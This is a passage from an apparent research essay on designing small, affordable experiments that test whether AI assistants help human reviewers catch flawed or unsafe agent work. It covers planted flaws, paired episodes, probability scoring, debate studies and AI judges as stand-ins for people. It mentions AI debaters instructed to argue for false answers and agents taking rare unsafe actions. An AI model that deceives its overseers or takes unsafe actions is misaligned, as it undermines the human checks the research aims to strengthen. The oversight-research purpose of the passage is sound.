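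Different reviewers have to judge the two versions, because nobody can review an episode afresh. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into the difficulty of the question and the luck of a single answer. Only the difficulty cancels. If episodes range evenly from ones that everybody gets wrong to ones that everybody gets right, difficulty accounts for a third of the variance. In that case r is at most 0.33, and pairing lowers the MDE by no more than 18%. (Miller's worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

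Pairing can increase statistical power much more in tests of AI models than in experiments with human reviewers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. Researchers can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and average out random variation, while each repeat by a human reviewer would take another 20 hours. The team should still pair its episodes, because it would then need 40 answer keys instead of 80.

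### Graded scores instead of right or wrong

A reviewer who has no idea whether an episode is sound must still accept or reject it, so they score 0 or 100 by chance. If they can give a probability instead, they can say 50% and score 50 either way.

In the best case, letting reviewers report probabilities instead of making them guess roughly halves the MDE. Suppose unaided reviewers find decisive evidence in 20% of episodes and know nothing about the rest. Their average score is 60 whether they guess on the rest or say 50%, but saying 50% reduces the standard deviation from 49 points to 20 and the MDE from 27 points to 14.

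People rarely know precisely how likely they are to be right. A reviewer who is 90% confident in every verdict scores 90 when right and 10 when wrong. This shrinks the gain and the noise by the same proportion, so the study is no more sensitive. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, reviewers became more confident with the new interface mainly when they were wrong. If pay depends on the score, researchers also need a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error.

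Reviewers can also give several verdicts per episode, for example on whether the agent met each of four requirements. If the correlation between these results is 0.3, their average has a little under half the variance of a single verdict, and the MDE falls to about 20 points. The reviewer reads the record only once, but the answer key needs four entries per episode, and the study no longer directly measures whether reviewers would have stopped bad work.

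### Planting known flaws

If a fifth of the team's 40 episodes are flawed, each condition has only eight flawed episodes for testing whether an assistant helps reviewers catch flaws. If reviewers catch half of the flaws without the assistant and all of them with it, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference 36% of the time. If the team plants flaws in 12 of the sound episodes, bringing the number of flawed episodes to 20, the test would detect the same difference 99% of the time.

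Planting flaws makes the gain in overall accuracy larger and barely changes the noise. In the earlier example, where an assistant raises the share of flaws caught from 50% to 80%, the gain is 15 points instead of 6. Lee shows mathematically that distributing a fixed number of judgments better across types of item helps only when most of the signal comes from a few types. For an assistant that finds mistakes, flawed episodes are one of those types.

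Experiments with AI judges also show gains concentrated on wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an AI critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic led judges to endorse wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right answers about as often as without it.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own mistakes, and reviewers may search more carefully when half the work is bad than when a fifth of it is. Planting flaws in nearly every episode would also leave too few sound episodes to show whether the assistant makes reviewers reject good work.

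A planted flaw gives researchers a sound and a flawed version of the same episode. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who object to judge accuracy as a measure, use a similar comparison. They have an AI system argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, and record the probability the judge gives to the system's answer each time. Their agent score difference is

log(probability when arguing for the truth) − log(probability when arguing for the falsehood)

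With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the measure is 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero, however honest the AI usually is. The measure is therefore better than accuracy for testing whether a form of oversight rewards honesty.

Measuring the acceptance rate for sound work minus the rate for flawed work does not by itself make a small study more sensitive. If judges either accept or reject, and half the work is flawed, this difference equals twice the accuracy, minus one, so both the gain and the noise double. Any extra sensitivity has to come from using probabilities or matched versions of the work.

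Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school math questions. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the AI debaters had a calculator. Debate scored highest, and consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone. They acknowledge that such results assume models can imitate dishonesty reasonably well when told to. An experiment with planted flaws similarly assumes that those flaws resemble real ones reasonably well.

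### Adjusting for difficulty

When pairing is impossible, such as when people supervise an agent live, researchers can predict each episode's difficulty from its length, pilot reviews or AI judges' performance on it, and subtract the predicted part from the result. If the prediction explains a share R² of the variance, the MDE is multiplied by √(1 − R²). Explaining 20% of the variance lowers the team's MDE from 27 points to 25.

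This adjustment removes the same noise as pairing, so a team that already pairs its episodes will gain little from it. Adjusting for reviewers' skill, measured by a short test beforehand, removes different noise. With 40 episodes, the team should choose one or two such variables before seeing the data, because estimating the effect of each one loses some precision and choosing them afterwards makes false alarms more likely.

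### Combining the improvements

Suppose unaided reviewers approve 70% of sound episodes and catch 50% of flawed ones, and an assistant raises the share caught to 80%. Favorable but plausible assumptions are that the two results for an episode have a correlation of 0.3, that using probabilities removes half of the remaining variance without shrinking the gain, and that adjusting for reviewers' skill removes a tenth of what is left. The remaining variance is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 31.5% of the original, which multiplies the MDE by about 0.56.

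| Design with 40 episodes per condition | True gain (points) | MDE (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes, a fifth of them flawed | 6 | 25 | 9% |
| Planted flaws, so that half are flawed | 15 | 27 | 30% |
| Also the same episodes in both conditions | 15 | 23 | 40% |
| Also probabilities instead of verdicts | 15 | 17 | 68% |
| Also an adjustment for reviewers' skill | 15 | 16 | 73% |

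Power rises from 9% to 73% even though the number of reviews stays at 80. The next table applies the same reduction in variance to other improvements, most of them from the earlier list of improvements that an experiment with tens of episodes could not detect.

| Improvement | Episodes per condition, simple design | Episodes per condition, better design |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80% instead of 50% of rare unsafe actions | 1,500 | 25, half with planted actions |
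| Accuracy rises from 60% to 85% | 50 | 16 |
| Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% | 152 | 48 |
| Accuracy rises from 75% to 85% | 250 | 80 |
| Accuracy rises from 90% to 95% | 435 | 140 |
| An assistant's benefit falls from 20 points to 10 with a newer agent | 670 for each agent | 210 for each agent |
| A cheaper procedure loses no more than 5 points | 1,000 | 320 |
| Accuracy rises from 75% to 80% | 1,100 | 350 |
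| Accuracy is 85% with one procedure and 88% with another | 2,000 | 630 |

The biggest change is for rare unsafe actions, which become practical to study, provided the planted ones resemble real ones. A 15-point gain comes almost within reach of 40 episodes. The remaining improvements still need at least 80, and most need hundreds. (The two smallest figures are rough, because the normal approximation is poor at those sizes.)

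Better design cannot remove all the noise. If the assistant's benefit varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study of 40 episodes whose results are meant to generalize to other episodes cannot have an MDE below about 9 points, so a 5-point gain would remain undetectable however well the study was designed.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

If AI systems could replace the human judges, researchers could collect as many judgments as they liked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and four models, three of them weaker, acted as judges. The experiments covered nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, and took about five million model calls.

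Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When debate gave judges information from a text they could not see, all but the weakest judge did clearly better than when answering on their own. On text questions with no hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

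When the AI could choose its own answer, it was wrong on only 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges did much better on those questions if a second AI argued against the first. When the first AI was right, they did somewhat worse with the opposing AI than without it, so overall accuracy partly hid the benefit.

Each task had only 128 questions, which limited precision even with five million calls. If debate's benefit varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the MDE for a single task would be at least about 5 points. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of human judges as a limitation and suggest studies with people.

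The few direct comparisons are mixed on whether AI judges predict human results. Khan and colleagues found that debate improved on unaided judging by 28 points for both people and AI judges, although the AI judges were less accurate throughout. Carro and colleagues later found that debate helped people, but several weaker AI judges gained nothing or got worse. The result also depends on which AI system is the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate worked only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant and worse with a weaker one, while a smaller model responded to both about equally.

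Outside debate experiments, *Judge AI* (2026) repeats earlier studies of professional judges under nearly identical conditions, but with a language model in the judges' place. The model followed precedent more closely than the judges had, and its decisions resembled those of students. Someone who had run only the AI version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how judges decide cases.

AI judges can agree closely with people on individual items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges and found that 27 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found the same for some AI judges of debate speeches, though strong models tended to give lower scores than people.

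An oversight experiment needs an accurate estimate of the difference between two conditions, and high agreement on individual items doesn't guarantee one. If an AI judge reaches the same verdict as people on 90% of reviews in each condition, the gain measured from its verdicts could still be up to 20 percentage points higher or lower than the gain measured from theirs.

AI judges have both exaggerated and missed differences in quality. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI systems on executives' decisions, found that an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with people's but exaggerated the gap between the best and worst systems. Such a judge could make a useless assistant look promising. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam more generously than the examiners did and failed to separate much better work from much worse, an error that could hide a useful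 assistant's benefit.

A safer approach is to use AI ratings alongside human ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI judge rate every item and people rate a random subset. The human ratings correct the AI's errors, so the estimate remains valid even if the AI judge is poor, though a poor judge saves fewer human reviews. If AI ratings explain a share R² of the variation in human ones, the number of human reviews can fall to at best n(1 − R²), where n is the number needed without AI.

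In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7, and 2,000 AI ratings reduce the human reviews needed from 200 to 65. An R² of 0.25 might be more realistic for long agent episodes. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% with the simple design would then take at least 114 human reviews per condition instead of 152, however many AI ratings the team collected. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, so the team would need a pilot to find out how many fewer human reviews it could use.

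AI judges are also useful for screening. A team with ten ideas for an assistant could try them all on AI judges and test the most promising with people, though the screening may discard something that would have helped human reviewers.

### Whether to run low-power studies

Even with these improvements, many affordable studies will have low power for realistic gains. *Power failure* (2013), by Button and colleagues, is the best-known case against such studies. It estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at between about 8% and 31%. A later reanalysis, *Power-up*, found that power varied widely between subfields but was far from adequate in all of them.

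Low power leads to missed effects and exaggerated estimates, and it also makes significant results less trustworthy. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula for the share of significant results that reflect a real effect:

power × R / (power × R + α)

Here R is the odds that a tested effect is real, and α is the significance level. Suppose one in five new assistants raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and the others do nothing, so R is 0.25. With 80% power, 80% of significant results would be real. With 30 episodes per condition and the simple design, power is 13% and only 39% of significant results would be real. Researchers who ran many such studies and trusted the significant results would mostly adopt useless assistants, after using thousands of hours of expert time.

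Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, rejects the idea that a study below 80% power is inadequate. A study's expected value keeps rising with its size, but each additional participant adds less than the one before, so halving the sample preserves more than half the value. Simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* roughly fit this pattern if one treats power as the measure of value. Power fell from 78% with 16 observations per group to 46% with eight and 22% with four, so the second halving kept slightly less than half.

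Bacchetti also notes that power calculations depend on guesses. In one review of trials in leading medical journals, more than half of the planned sample sizes were off by a factor of two or more because researchers had misjudged how much the outcome would vary. After a study ends, its estimate and confidence interval are more useful than its power. Bacchetti describes a trial of vitamins in pregnancy whose results implied that treating 39 women would prevent one death or other serious outcome. The p-value was 0.07, and the investigators concluded that the vitamins did not reduce the rate of these outcomes. Because the treatment was cheap and safe, Bacchetti considers the result very encouraging.

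In *Small sample size is not the real problem* (2013), a reply to Button and colleagues, Bacchetti argues that researchers should weigh a study's value against its cost. One rule Bacchetti recommends for new topics is to choose the sample size that minimizes total cost divided by the square root of the sample size. When every episode costs the same, this means spending as much on the episodes as on setting up the study. If setup costs $160,000 and each episode needs two reviews at $2,000 each, the rule gives 40 episodes.

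Bayesian analysis lets a team use a small study without taking its estimate at face value. The team starts with a prior, the range of gains it considers plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the result. Suppose the prior is centered on 5 points with a standard deviation of 7, which roughly fits the published gains. If reviewers judge 18 of 30 episodes correctly without the assistant and 22 of 30 with it, the observed gain is 13 points, but the updated estimate is 7, with a 95% interval from −5 to +19. The probability that the assistant helps rises from 76% to 88%, which could justify using a cheap assistant while collecting more data.

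The same prior would reduce a significant 23-point gain to about 10, which addresses the worry about exaggeration. But with so little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A skeptic whose prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points would estimate a gain of less than 1 point after seeing 22 correct judgments against 18. The published gains may also be too high, in which case a prior based on them would be too high as well.

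Pooling small studies makes them more informative. With 30 episodes per condition, the simple design measures a gain from 60% to 70% with a standard error of about 12 points. Pooling K such studies divides the variance by K. If the true gain varies between studies because teams use different agents and tasks, this adds variance, which only more studies can reduce. The table shows how many studies are needed to detect an average gain of 10 points with 80% power.

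| Standard deviation of the true gain between studies | Studies needed, simple design | Studies needed, better design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 | 4 |
| 5 points | 14 | 6 |
| 10 points | 20 | 12 |

Twelve studies with the simple design would require 720 reviews, which would cost about $1.4 million at 20 hours per review and $100 an hour. Pooling saves no reviewing time compared with one large study, but it spreads the cost across teams and tests the assistant on more kinds of work.

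Pooling small studies works only if teams publish every result and measure accuracy in compatible ways. If the true gain is 10 points and only studies with significant improvements are published, those studies will show an average gain of about 30 points, and adding more of them will not correct the error. Registered reports reduce this problem because a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the result. If teams do both, Bacchetti's case seems stronger for long agent episodes, since few teams could pay for a large study and the alternative is usually no human data at all.
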